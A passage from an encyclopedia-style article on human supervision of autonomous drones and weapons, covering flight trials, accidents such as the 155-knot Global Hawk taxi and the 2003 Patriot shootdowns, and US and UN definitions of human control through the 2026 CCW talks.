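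Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich tested the planner with professional German Army aviators, who were closer to real operators than the MIT students were. The aviators flew full simulated missions with and without the planner's support, so the tests can show what the software adds to an operator's work. The MIT experiment instead varied the operator's contribution while keeping the planner, to find out what a person adds to the software. Because the German tests always included an operator, even a large benefit from the planner wouldn't mean that it needed a human supervisor.

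The MIT experiments also relied on simulated vehicles, although the same displays have controlled small real aircraft and ground vehicles.

### Directing a planner in ordinary language

Software that understands ordinary language could save operators some of the work of turning an aim into tasks and weights. With UAV-SwarmAgent, a 2026 system, the operator types one sentence to start a search. This might suit operators, because in older research Hanson and colleagues found that people planning routes for several drones thought mostly about their overall goals and tactics, and less about numerical scores. These operators wanted to understand why the software recommended a plan, and the researchers argued that they would trust it more if they could tell it their goals.

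Typing a sentence is quicker than adjusting five settings, but it can leave more room for misunderstanding. "Watch the harbour closely" could mean keeping one drone there all the time, visiting it every few minutes, or giving up the search elsewhere. The software has to choose one meaning and convert it into something the planner can score. An operator who sees only the finished route may not notice that it chose the wrong one. Showing the resulting tasks and priorities before the vehicles act would let the operator check, but checking would use up some of the time saved by typing.

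A convincing test of language control would have some participants direct the planner in ordinary language and others use menus, and would also run the planner alone on the same missions. The MIT experiments made these comparisons only in part. Researchers would count both the targets found and the instructions that the software misunderstood and the operator failed to correct. They would also include the participants who worked badly with the system.

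## Flight trials, accidents and combat use

Trials with real vehicles show that one person can launch and direct many of them at once. They provide much less evidence that this person would notice a mistake in time to correct it, because the trials mainly tested whether the vehicles worked. Accident reports cover missed mistakes but leave out cases where an operator caught an error in time to prevent an accident.

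### The X-45A flights

In January 2003, the US Office of Naval Research and the company Geneva Aerospace ran a trial with one operator and three aircraft. DARPA nevertheless described a flight on 1 August 2004 as the first in which a single operator controlled two uncrewed aircraft. *X-45A Demonstrates First Multi-Vehicle Operations* reports that the two X-45As took off four minutes apart and joined up in a preset formation at the operator's command. Both followed the same mission plan, so the operator mainly had to monitor them.

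Two X-45As had more to decide in a simulated combat exercise on 4 February 2005. They flew separately to the exercise area, identified two threats that appeared without warning, planned their attacks and jointly "destroyed" them, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *February 4, 2005* (2021).

Two accounts of a similar flight later that year differ on the operator's role. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2005), published two days after the flight of 10 August, reports that two X-45As detected an air-defence system on a test range, avoided it, and then planned and carried out an attack by themselves. A pilot on the ground monitored them and could have interrupted at any time, which is management by exception. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS* also reports that the onboard software avoided an unplanned threat, and adds that it chose which aircraft would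 attack based on position, weapons and fuel. But in this account the aircraft attacked only after the pilot-operator had checked the plan, which is closer to management by consent.

The museum gives only the year, so it may be describing a different flight. Its account is probably more reliable, since it comes from the Air Force and fits the programme's 2002 concept, in which an operator consented to each weapon release. But it is unclear from the word "checked" what the aircraft would have done if the operator had ignored the plan.

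Neither account mentions a bad plan that the operator had to reject. If all the plans were good, an operator who approved them without reading them would have had a perfect record. According to NASA's *X-45 Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle (UCAV)*, a T-33 jet carried the X-45A's mission computers before the drone's first mission, and the team could rehearse each mission with the jet on autopilot and a pilot aboard. This helped to validate the plans and train the staff. However, someone who has already watched a mission run correctly knows what to expect, which an operator in combat often won't.

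Two aircraft is also fewer than the three to five that planners had hoped to give each UCAV operator. *Innovative Development*, a RAND history of the Global Hawk programme, reports that early trials of the large, high-altitude surveillance drone never demonstrated control of even two aircraft at once. Accidents had left the team with no more than two flyable aircraft at any time.

The Global Hawk trials include a good example of steering rather than monitoring. According to one operator, crews were supposed to use the aircraft like a "wind-up toy" that follows its programme. An Air Force test squadron instead learned to "trick" it into photographing targets that weren't in the plan. Users of the imagery came to value this ability highly, although the original design had not included it. The history doesn't measure how much the crews' changes improved the missions. One of the MIT participants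 also used the word "trick" about the four-vehicle planner.

The MIT simulation compared an operator's decisions with those of a "perfectly obedient" operator, but none of the flight trials covered here did, including the MIT team's own outdoor runs with small real vehicles.

### One commander and about 100 robots

A later DARPA programme, OFFSET, tested much larger groups of small, cheap robots at military training sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's commanders at the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that a single human can.

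The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a 3D model of the town, and had no direct view of the vehicles. The team had prepared a mission plan in advance and tested it in simulation. During the mission, the commander started its phases one at a time and added "tactics", such as inspecting the outside of a building. If the commander didn't name vehicles, the software picked suitable ones nearby. Each vehicle then worked out its own route, and charged drones could replace those with low batteries.

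In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. By the definitions used so far, the commander was on the loop for the vehicles' movements, which needed no approval, but was more like the operators who steer a planner when it came to the overall mission.

The interface grouped vehicles that shared a tactic and let the commander direct each group as a unit, so the commander didn't have to watch 100 vehicles separately. One example screen shows 69 vehicles, and another lists five tactics in progress. Five is well within the range that operators managed in the older simulator tests, though one tactic can be much more complicated than one robot in a maze.

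The researchers estimated workload with wearable sensors and a noise meter. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined five components (cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech) into an overall estimate. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% reached that level, which at five seconds each is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues write in their abstract that workload crossed the threshold "frequently", which is consistent with the low total if the overload came in many short bursts. IEEE Spectrum describes it as occurring in brief periods.

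The 3.2% is a rough figure. The visual component of the workload estimates came from an existing model, not from measurements of the commanders, even though they worked in a headset and had a lot to look at. The other components relied on neural networks trained on a laboratory task in which people supervised a simulated aircraft. The researchers had validated the method on several other tasks, but couldn't build a model of these field missions in advance.

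Only two people commanded the swarm. Both had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Using experienced operators made sense because the exercise was expensive and had safety risks, but their results are closer to a best case than to what a newly trained soldier would achieve.

Although one person commanded the swarm, a larger crew kept it running. Crew members changed the drones' batteries during the long shifts. Simulated enemies put so many drones out of action that someone had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to "revive" them. Some OFFSET missions mixed real and simulated vehicles, and the interface handled both in the same way.

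Neglecting a robot is more acceptable when the robot is cheap. The ones in this swarm cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each, while a Predator without its sensors cost $2.4 million around the time of the X-45A flights. If a commander doesn't notice that one small drone has stopped working, the others can often finish the job. Similarly, in the MIT simulation, an overloaded operator did better after giving up on one of his four drones. Neglecting a drone that carried a live weapon would be much harder to defend.

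ZME Science, a popular science site, reports that overload in the swarm trials often came when the commander had to devise new tactics or reconsider assignments, and less from the number of robots. On this point, the swarm results agree with Galster and colleagues' 2006 simulator result for operators with four to eight drones. Neither result shows how many faulty robots or wrong identifications an operator would catch.

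*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a more ambitious attempt by a second team at the same exercise to put more than 150 autonomous vehicles under one operator.

### The Global Hawk that taxied at 155 knots

The first serious failures of on-the-loop supervision in this period each involved a single aircraft. On 6 December 1999, a Global Hawk developed a temperature problem in its electronics compartment, and the crew ordered it back early, which put it into a contingency mode. Because the airfield was busy, it had to use a secondary plan for landing and taxiing. It landed safely and, according to Liang (2000) in *Air Force*, came to a full stop.

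The crew then commanded the aircraft to taxi. They did not know that the plan set the speed for that stretch at 155 knots, or about 287 kilometres an hour. The aircraft accelerated, failed to make a turn and ran off the runway, collapsing its nose gear and damaging its sensors.

Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, traces the 155-knot taxi speed to the planning software. When two successive points on a route differed greatly in altitude, the software treated the difference as a descent and set the speed between them to 155 knots. Its developers hadn't expected two points on the ground to differ by that much, but two points on the taxi route did.

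Williams writes that the software performed "as designed", though his earlier review, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004), called this a software bug. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the program followed its rule correctly but the rule was wrong for that situation. Cummings and colleagues later described the same brittleness in planning algorithms.

A person could have caught the error at several points. Once the planners had settled the targets, writing and validating a Global Hawk mission plan took three to five weeks, including ten days set aside for validation. Yet *Innovative Development* reports that nobody had validated the taxi commands for this contingency. The staff were working on five or more missions at once, with software that couldn't easily handle flights with hundreds of waypoints. The test squadron said afterwards that it had expected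 mission planning to break down.

On the day of the accident, the crew had little chance of noticing the number. Their main task was to monitor the aircraft and control its sensors. An Air Force analysis that Williams summarises found that status reports were hard to interpret because they used hexadecimal (base-16) code and didn't show how readings changed over time. It also suggested that operators didn't follow the mission-planning software closely, which made them less aware of what the aircraft was doing and less able to deal with faults.

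Williams proposes that the screen show an aircraft's intended speed when a crew orders it to taxi. A crew that saw "155 knots" beside a taxi command could have taken as long as it needed to query the speed while the aircraft was standing still. Once the aircraft began to accelerate, the crew probably had very little time to decide. Neither author reports how long the crew had or whether anyone tried to stop the aircraft.

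The failure behind the Global Hawk accident began weeks earlier, when people approved a plan without checking all its branches, so it is a little unfair to describe the accident only as operators missing an error. The Air Force halted Global Hawk flights until March 2000 and changed how it validated plans. Changing validation would probably help most, though planners can't anticipate every contingency and some errors will still reach the crew.

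### Operators who couldn't intervene

Williams collected similar accidents with other drones. The machine's behaviour was the immediate problem in these cases, but what the operator knew and could do also mattered.

| Accident | What happened | What limited the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Army Hunter, date not given | The aircraft descended and crashed after one pilot handed it to another | Maintenance staff had left the autopilot off. The second pilot assumed it was on and didn't notice the descent |
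| Navy Fire Scout, November 2000 | The helicopter shut down its engine at 498 feet (about 150 metres) | Damaged antennas produced a false altitude, so the control system concluded that it had landed |
| Helios, June 2003 | The aircraft broke up in turbulence | The pilot's panel offered only autopilot-style commands and couldn't warn of an approaching loss of control |
| Army Shadow, date not given | The engine stopped as the aircraft approached to land | The ground station was still sending a shutdown command meant for another aircraft, and the screen didn't make this clear |

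The Helios pilot was watching the flight and had authority over it, but lacked the controls needed to save the aircraft. The accident investigators also found that several demands on his attention, including a handover of control, were building up about ten minutes before the accident. An operator who spotted the turbulence sooner might still have been unable to save the aircraft with the same control panel.

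Even a working control can be slow. Williams reports that Predator pilots couldn't override the autopilot with the flight controls while it was switched on. Switching it off meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average. The pilot's main display didn't show whether the autopilot was on. Pilots formally had full control of the aircraft, but this process was usually too slow when they had to intervene within five seconds.

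The Shadow accident shows that a stop command can itself be dangerous. The crew issued the command to shut down an aircraft that had already crashed, but the damaged aircraft never received it. The command stayed pending in the ground station. When the station took over a second Shadow, it sent the command to that aircraft.

A Global Hawk had been lost in a comparable way on 29 March 1999. Staff at Nellis Air Force Base tested a code that orders an aircraft to end its flight, unaware that a Global Hawk was in the air over a neighbouring range. At high altitude, it could receive signals from much further away than most aircraft. It carried out the command, and the aircraft and its sensors, worth an estimated $45 million, were destroyed. *Innovative Development* points out that there was no human in the loop, in the air or on the ground, to disregard the command.

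Designers usually add an emergency stop in case the machine malfunctions. These two cases suggest they also need to control who can send the stop command, which vehicle will receive it, and how the crew can cancel it. An extra confirmation step would help with all three, but it would also delay the stop in a real emergency.

Williams's figures can't show how often operators fail to intervene. Most of the records he used were short summaries, and some were a single sentence. He had only three Global Hawk accident reports, one of which was too brief to classify. Until shortly before his review, the Army had classed its drones as vehicles, not aircraft, and investigated their accidents as vehicle accidents.

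In his comparison of aircraft types, human factors played a part in 67% of Predator accidents but only 21% of Shadow accidents. The lower percentage doesn't mean that Shadow operators were better supervisors. A Predator pilot flew with a joystick and pedals, while the Shadow landed automatically, so Shadow operators had fewer opportunities to make a handling error. Automation also added some mechanical failures, as the automatic landing system failed in a quarter of the Shadow accidents.

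These records also do not measure attention during long, quiet flights, which earlier vigilance research suggests could be a serious problem. The longest early Global Hawk test flight lasted 27.2 hours, far longer than any of the MIT simulator sessions.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot missile system caused the best-documented deaths among these systems. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News also reports that a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same campaign.

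Patriot was one of the first American tactical systems that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). In its automatic mode, the crew is on the loop.

The Tornado was returning from a mission on 23 March when a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the battery had 60 seconds to identify the approaching object. That is twice the 30-second veto period in the MIT experiment, but the Patriot crew had to work out whether a fast-moving dot was friendly. The MIT participants already had a list of targets and an intelligence message to compare with it.

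*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports US Central Command's finding that, in the F/A-18 case on 2 April, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Extra supervisors offer little protection if they all rely on the same misleading information, which may have happened here.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on Patriot's performance. The task force's explanation puts more weight on how the Army had set up the system. MIT Technology Review quotes its conclusion that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". The equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft by radio performed very poorly. The batteries also had little or no contact with other military systems, such as the radar planes whose crews were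 tracking friendly aircraft and could have told the batteries to hold their fire.

The missed intervention therefore had at least three causes: the machine misclassified an aircraft, the operators had learned to accept its classifications, and they lacked a second source that could have changed their minds. Without one, even a crew that distrusted the software would have had to guess. In the emergency-drone experiment, most experts accepted a false report even though they had the drone's video.

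The task force recognised that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic procedure, but the situation in Iraq was different. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British, and questioned why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all.

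Coyle's objection matters because false alarms depend on the number of friendly aircraft in the air as well as the system's accuracy. Suppose a system mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile and always recognises a real missile. If it tracks 5,000 friendly flights and ten missiles, it will raise 15 missile alarms, five of them for friendly aircraft. The system classifies 99.9% of what it tracks correctly, but a third of its alarms are false. An operator who trusts it because it is nearly always right will trust it too much when it recommends firing.

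These invented figures help explain how good software and sensible people could produce such a bad result. A spokesman for Raytheon, the Patriot's maker, said the task force's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed, according to SpaceNews. Williams describes the Global Hawk and the Fire Scout in almost the same words. In all three cases, the design didn't fit the situation in which people used it.

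The task force recommended "more operator involvement and control", which it said would require new software, displays and training. Restricting the automatic mode was a quicker step. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a newsletter and a weaker source than the official reports, states that American commanders barred crews from using fully automatic mode after the F/A-18 was lost. This would have required a person to decide on each launch, but would not have given that person more time or a clearer radar picture.

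Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the task force found the weakness "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

The shootdowns are consistent with the laboratory evidence on automation bias, since people accepted a machine's wrong answer under time pressure. They don't show whether management by exception causes more wrong strikes than management by consent. To compare the two, researchers would need to know how many friendly aircraft Patriot crews correctly spared in each mode, and the accounts of the shootdowns don't include this.

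### Ukraine and the tests reported in 2026

In Ukraine, radio jamming has been a strong reason to move more of a drone's control on board. If a drone loses the link to its pilot but can steer itself for the last part of the flight, it may still reach a target that the pilot has already chosen.

Under this arrangement, the pilot is in the loop when choosing the target, on the loop during the approach while the link works and there is time to call off the attack, and out of the loop after that. If a civilian walks into view in those last seconds, nobody can reverse the pilot's earlier decision to attack.

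A poor link can also reduce the operator's control without breaking contact. If the video arrives late, the operator sees what has already happened, and a command to abort takes further time to arrive. The X-45A pilot could interrupt "at any time", but only while the aircraft was receiving. The OFFSET robots were also periodically out of contact, because their network needed a clear line of sight to its base station.

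Claims of full autonomy in combat are harder to assess. According to reports in 2026, fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in an earlier test. Footage could confirm that a drone hit someone, but it wouldn't normally show whether software or a remote pilot had selected the target, or whether anyone could have called off the attack. Confirming those points would require the drone's records, or testimony from people with no interest in promoting it. Until then, the operator's absence is best treated as unconfirmed, even where the deaths are well established.

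In a Swedish demonstration in January 2026, a drone chose a target and struck it while a pilot stood by. The pilot was on the loop if they could see which target the drone had chosen and had time to stop the strike. Being "on standby" doesn't establish either. The successful strike is evidence that the drone could complete the task, but it doesn't show whether the pilot could have corrected an error.

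### Numbers and speed

Even with a perfect link, an operator can run out of time. The operator in the Tornado case had 60 seconds available. If checking one object properly takes 20 seconds, that is enough for three objects that arrive together, with no time to spare for a difficult one. If six arrive together, three go unchecked.

Under management by consent, the battery doesn't fire at those three, and any that are missiles get through. Under management by exception, it fires at all three, including any that are friendly aircraft. The mode therefore determines which mistake an overloaded crew will make. Management by exception can be reasonable during a mass missile attack but reckless when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

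Faster attacks, like additional targets, reduce the time available to check each object. If that time falls from 60 seconds to 15, the operator in this example can't finish checking one object. A second operator would help with the six slow objects, because each person could check three, but not with the one fast object. Better displays might shorten the check, but the Patriot crews also needed information from outside the battery.

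When an attack leaves no time for checks, people can still exercise control beforehand by deciding where a system may operate, which kinds of object it may engage, and when the crew may switch on automatic mode. American commanders in Iraq reportedly made this last kind of decision only after the second shootdown.

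## Definitions in weapons policy and arms control

In weapons policy, a person "on the loop" is usually someone who can stop a weapon from attacking a target it has selected. This role is narrower than the one envisioned in most drone programmes of the 2000s, because it leaves out most of the planning. Cummings and Mitchell had already applied the phrase in 2008 to operators of simulated drones that fired unless the operator objected.

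### Three kinds of robotic weapon

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on fully autonomous weapons by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, sorts robotic weapons into three categories by their level of human involvement. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a person's command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input.

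Human Rights Watch brought some order to the debate with this scheme, which it presented as a common way of classifying robotic weapons. According to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, critics had previously tended to mix up fully autonomous weapons with drones in general.

The scheme covers only target selection and the use of force, so it classifies some systems differently from engineering papers. Cummings and colleagues called their four-vehicle system "human-on-the-loop", but it is an in-the-loop weapon under these definitions because its armed drone never fired without approval. The phrase "on the loop" in an engineering paper is therefore not enough to establish whether the machine may fire by itself.

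### Supervised weapons in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 of 21 November 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that people used this definition widely in international debate because countries had not agreed on one.

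The Pentagon's definition includes "human-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further input to attack. Human Rights Watch calls these on-the-loop weapons, though the Pentagon's definition does not contain the word "loop".

In US policy, a supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon. A country that gave up autonomous weapons under this definition would also have to give up supervised ones, probably including the Patriot in automatic mode.

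When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, it changed "human operator" to "operator" and "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out the removal of "human", but the change seems to make little difference. Sari (2026), in a legal paper on target selection, notes that the new directive defines an operator as a person, so any assessment left to the operator is still a human one. The new definition of autonomous weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is "not limited to" supervised ones, which makes it explicit that the category also includes weapons nobody can override.

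The 2023 text is probably still current. GlobalSpec's standards catalogue entry for *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists only versions from 2012, 2017 and 2023, and Sari's 2026 paper still cites the 2023 one. Catalogues can be slow to add new versions, so this isn't conclusive.

The original US Department of Defense directive also restricted supervised weapons to defending crewed bases, ships and other platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive very fast or in very large numbers. Such attacks are the strongest case for letting a machine act first. The weapons could not select people as targets.

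Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before anyone develops or fields them. In 2023 the Pentagon widened the exemptions to include supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and target only equipment, Breaking Defense reports. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told the magazine that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The reasons for the original exception apply less well to uncrewed vehicles. No crew will die if the weapon reacts too slowly. The supervisor is also away from the vehicle and depends on a radio link, while one on a crewed ship can be in the same room as the controls.

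### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main requirement of the US Department of Defense directive is that all these weapons, supervised or not, be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a fixed level. A commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack by deciding where to send a weapon and what it may attack, so a weapon could meet the requirement without anyone watching it. Supervision alone might not satisfy the requirement if the supervisor had no real chance to judge anything.

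The Pentagon also requires evidence that weapons work under realistic conditions. A realistic test of a supervised weapon should include the supervisor, with no more time or information than they would have in combat. It should also include rare errors, since the simulator studies described earlier suggest that people are worst at catching those.

In international talks in March 2026, American diplomats rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They argued that existing law doesn't require fixed standards of control, and that such standards could restrict legitimate military capabilities.

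The terms "judgment" and "control" can lead to different results. A commander who launches a weapon after careful thought has exercised judgment, but no longer has control over the weapon if nobody can recall it when the situation changes.

### What the weapons definitions leave out

The clearest difference between the older role of operator (human in the loop) and the newer role of supervisor (human on the loop) is that a weapon ready to fire waits for an operator's approval, but fires unless a supervisor stops it.

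| Role | Work described | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| UCAV operator, as planned in 2002 | Starts missions, monitors several aircraft, consents to weapon release | The aircraft holds its fire |
| Operator of the four-vehicle system | Labels targets, adds search tasks, edits schedules, approves launches | The drone holds its fire |
| Supervisor of an on-the-loop weapon (Human Rights Watch, 2012) | Oversees the robot and can override it | The robot attacks |
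| Supervisor of an autonomous weapon (Directive 3000.09) | Can override the weapon | The weapon attacks |

The lower two rows also omit setting goals and reshaping plans, tasks at which some of the MIT participants did better than the planner alone. These definitions only classify weapons, so an army can still ask the supervisor of an autonomous weapon to choose its search area and set its priorities. But the definitions don't require this, and a weapon counts as supervised even if the operator can only press a stop button and never does.

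The Pentagon's definition does not specify how much time an operator must have to override the weapon. It describes the equipment, requiring that the weapon be "designed to allow operators to override" it. A weapon that gave its operator two seconds to intervene would qualify, although the operator would in practice be out of the loop.

### Speed, jamming and the veto

Supporters of supervised weapons argue that waiting for human approval is becoming too slow, or impossible where an enemy jams the radio link. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose the targets. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The article also reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when jamming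 cuts off their pilots.

David Omand, who ran the British intelligence agency GCHQ in the 1990s, has come to hold a similar view. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from combatants. It also doubted that they could ever judge proportionality, the legal rule against civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

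He told The Guardian in 2026 that faster warfare and better AI had changed his mind. Mail.ru's *Будущему оружию с искусственным интеллектом потребовался моральный кодекс*, a Russian account of the interview, reports his argument that designers can now put existing military ethics into a form a machine can apply. The software could assess whether a target is lawful, whether civilians would be hurt and whether the identification is correct.

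Omand wants to keep people in control in some form, but expects that they will have to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". In the Russian account, his phrase becomes something closer to "aware of what is going on", which omits the idea that people can intervene.

Omand's argument depends more on the software than on the supervisor. If the software applies the rules well, the supervisor will seldom have to act. Otherwise, the supervisor has to notice its errors at the same pace that led Omand to give the machine more to do. The Patriot crews in 2003 were in roughly this position, and they accepted the machine's mistake.

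Jamming also cuts off the supervisor, so it is an argument for weapons that can continue without anyone. US policy already restricts this for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected. The US Department of Defense required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform doesn't select new targets when it loses contact, though it can still attack the target its operator chose.

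Critics doubt that a veto is worth much even when the link works. Human Rights Watch warns that operators who don't understand how a weapon generates its target recommendations may be unable to scrutinise them and intervene. This problem is separate from lack of time. Even with ten minutes to decide, an operator who doesn't know why the software has marked a lorry as hostile may have no better evidence after looking at it again.

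Campaigners have argued that human control over weapons must be "meaningful". *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memo to diplomats from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". A stop button alone doesn't meet this standard, because a person also has to be able to use it well. Meaningful control is harder to verify than the presence of a button, because an inspector has to watch crews at work to learn whether they can tell when to press it.

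### Orders and limits set beforehand

One reply to the critics is "meaningful human command", the subject of an April 2026 paper. It moves control to the orders and limits that people set before an attack. The chair of the UN's expert group had already asked countries whether a person can exercise control before a weapon selects its target (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

Suppose a commander checks that a valley is empty of civilians, then sends a drone to attack armoured vehicles there during the next 30 minutes. The commander can take as long as necessary to make this decision, so the objection about time is much weaker. The drone also carries these limits on board, so they still apply if the link fails.

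But the valley can change after the drone leaves. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each minute that a civilian vehicle drives in. The chance of at least one arriving is then about 10% over five minutes and 45% over 30. If the mission is limited to five minutes, the commander still knows a lot from the original check, but a 30-minute mission needs a supervisor who can see the valley and call off the attack.

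Commanders also have to understand what the drone will classify as an armoured vehicle. If it mistakes tractors for tanks, an order to attack only tanks won't protect a farmer. The critics' objection about understanding therefore still applies to command. Command gives people more time to test the software and study the area, which should help, but they can still get it wrong. People had weeks to check the Global Hawk's plan, for example, and it still taxied at 155 knots.

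The proposal answers the objection about time fairly well, at least for short missions in familiar places. A military that relied on it would need to set strict limits on area and duration and accept that some weapons will return without attacking anything.

### The UN text of September 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

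In September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a report containing the elements of a possible future instrument. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the date as 4 September, while AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the agreement on the 5th. The talks ran past midnight, and the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed "stopping the clock" so that the session would officially end on time.

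The report characterises these systems as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and attack a target without human intervention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek account. In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, In den Bosch explains before the adoption that he reads this characterisation as depending on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or its designers' intentions. A weapon that can attack by itself would therefore seem to be covered even with a human supervisor on the loop, as it is under the US directive.

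In den Bosch also drew a distinction that affects orders given beforehand. The people planning an attack choose the targets if they pick out a particular enemy formation, but the system selects them if the planners name only a type of target and leave it to decide which objects fit. The order to attack any armoured vehicle in the valley names only a type of target, so the drone would still count as a lethal autonomous weapon, however carefully the commander had set the limits.

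The group chose its words on the human role carefully. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Presenting the final report a week after its adoption, In den Bosch described a requirement for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript. The United States had refused "human control" six months earlier, and may have found this wording easier to accept because "human" comes before "judgment" but not before "control".

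Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reads the phrase as affirming human control, and welcomes it. Türkiye's delegate read it more narrowly, telling the meeting that it set no new legal standard and shouldn't be taken to require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised earlier, which is close to the idea of human command. Russia agreed that human control matters for compliance, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

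The text is open enough to interpretation that a country could probably accept it and still field on-the-loop weapons, or weapons whose only human control is an order given in advance. It would be harder to defend a weapon whose users had no idea what it would do.

The group softened the text even on that point. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The text still requires that people can understand how a weapon is used and what effects to expect, but In den Bosch had changed this passage too. He explained on 3 September, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that because it is difficult to ensure that someone understands a weapon, the draft now required only that the weapon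 "can be understood". A weapon could therefore meet this requirement even if its supervisor has never learned how it works.

The group recommended that the CCW's members endorse the elements of its report, which is not a treaty, at their Review Conference in November and decide what the group should do next. Austria complained that a few delegations had made far-reaching changes at the last minute, but still wanted the text to serve as the basis for negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 countries by then supported moving to negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, more than half of its membership.

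### The November 2026 Review Conference

The conference decides by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. It ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

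Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, while large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed this. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, before the UN meeting, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent much of the last night arguing over a few words.

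Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommended a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restrict the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks.

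The ICRC's proposed ban would apply whether or not someone was supervising the weapon. That would avoid much of the argument over whether a veto is meaningful, at least for attacks on people. The ban resembles the old US rule that supervised defensive weapons may not select humans as targets, but it would cover every autonomous weapon.

Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a process outside the current UN framework. Willing countries could then agree on stricter rules without Russia's or America's consent. Those rules wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out, probably including some of the main producers of autonomous weapons.

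## Definitions in civilian research, standards and law

Civilian researchers' definitions kept more of the human's role in steering the planner than weapons policy did. For example, people who supervise emergency drones set goals and pass on information as well as watch for mistakes. EU law calls similar work "human oversight" and does not use "loop" terms.

### Emergency-response drones

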